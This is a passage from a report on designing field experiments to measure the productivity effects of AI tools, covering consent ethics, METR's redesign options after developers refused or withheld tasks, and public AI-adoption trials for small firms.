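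The main drawback of varying the fee is that it requires many firms. Even with thousands of people, the Norwegian estimates for those persuaded by a prize had wide margins of error. Dividing 66 firms by fee would reveal little, although a trial of that size could still test whether a higher fee attracts different kinds of firm.

### Experiments that people don't know about

In a *natural field experiment*, people go about their ordinary business without knowing they are being studied. List prefers this design because nobody signs up, so expected gains from the study can't affect who is in it. People still choose whether to shop at a store or use a website, but the experiment doesn't affect that choice. They also don't change their behaviour for an observer. Conversable Economist's *The Generalizability Problem* (2026) gives an example from Walmart, where List is chief economist and his team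 is testing what persuades more than 6,000 suppliers to cut their carbon emissions.

An employer can randomly switch on an AI assistant for half its staff without announcing a study, which removes selection among workers. But the employer still has to agree, so selection among firms remains. A software vendor could reduce that selection by switching on a new AI feature for a random half of its business customers. The results would cover every customer, including those that would have refused a trial, but not firms that use a competitor's software or none. The vendor would also decide whether to release the results.

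A researcher who runs the experiment in an office gives up some control. A laboratory experimenter can make sure that the control group doesn't use AI, but forbidding office staff to borrow a colleague's login would hint at the experiment.

The usual objection is the lack of consent. Scott Desposato's *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* reports how scholars and members of the public judged two hypothetical experiments. Both groups disliked experiments without informed consent, and in some cases half of the respondents said they would rather not be in one.

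List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, replies that governments and companies impose untested policies and prices on people every day without asking, and he thinks it is better to test a change before extending it to everyone. He also cites the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding document of American research ethics, which allows researchers to withhold information only if doing so is truly necessary, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is a plan to inform participants afterwards where appropriate. American rules let ethics boards waive consent on similar terms. List still thinks it is ethically better to tell participants about a study and get their consent when knowing about it wouldn't distort the result.

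His reply is persuasive about introducing the tool, because employers already introduce AI assistants without asking each worker. It is weaker about the measurements, because if managers could use a study's records of individual output to decide whom to dismiss, the risk would be more than minimal, and workers would have had no chance to object.

### METR's options for a new design

The developers in METR's experiment almost certainly knew they were in one, since METR told them when to work without AI. After refusals and withheld tasks spoiled the results, METR listed six ways to continue.

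| Option | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Developers go without AI for less time, so fewer should refuse | More expensive per hour, and says little about long projects |
| Records of AI use in real work | Nobody has to give up AI | No lottery, so users may differ from non-users |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | Can reach many people | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
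| Set tasks, done with or without AI | Developers can't hold back the tasks that suit AI | The tasks may not resemble their own work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No developers to recruit | Measures what agents can do, which may differ from what people gain |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers refuse, and the estimate is less precise |

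METR explains the last trade-off. A developer who risks losing AI for the whole study has more reason to stay away than one who loses it for half the tasks. Precision also suffers when each developer is in only one group, because a few fast programmers on one side can distort the result. The original design largely cancels out differences in skill by comparing each developer's work with and without AI.

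A company can reduce refusals by promising everyone the tool and using a lottery only to decide who gets it first, as the electronics manufacturer in the coding trials did. But the comparison then lasts only until everyone else gets the tool.

### Public programmes for small firms

Several public AI programmes have had trouble finding enough firms of any kind, even though governments can reach firms that no vendor would pursue and so could recruit a more typical sample. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to run a fund for AI training in small businesses as a randomized trial. It promoted the fund through trade bodies and webinars for four months before the April 2024 launch, but too few firms applied to make a trial feasible, according to its *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund*.

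A London programme for shops, restaurants and similar businesses ran a trial in which some firms attended events, others received a caseworker and a voucher, and a control group got only written information. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha report in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority* that both treatment groups did more towards adopting AI, but the sample was too small for a robust estimate. Recruitment can also fail because communication is confusing. In a technology trial with small firms, Innovation Growth Lab found that participants were confused because some organisations ran the events while the researchers wrote to participants separately about surveys.

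Newer trials also rely on firms that come forward. *AI Adoption in SMEs* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) recruits small firms that have expressed interest in improving their use of AI. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) is a registered trial of AI workshops for small and medium-sized Czech firms. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) targets the population of small and medium-sized British firms, but firms enrol in workshops over time. That trial, which runs until the end of December 2026, will also use official company records, so it may be able to follow firms that stop answering surveys. Volunteers may be close to the right sample for judging a voluntary programme, but they are a poor guide to firms that never reply.

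No published AI trial appears to have drawn its firms at random from a business register. A government could do so by sending vouchers for an AI tool to a random sample of registered firms and comparing their tax records with those of firms that got no voucher. Firms would not have to join a study, and the records would include those that ignored the voucher. However, the average effect could be hard to detect. If 5% of firms used the voucher and gained 10%, the average gain across all the firms that received one would be 0.5%. Detecting a 0.5% gain takes about 400 times as many firms as detecting a 10% gain, and the result would still show the gain only for firms that adopt the tool because of a voucher.
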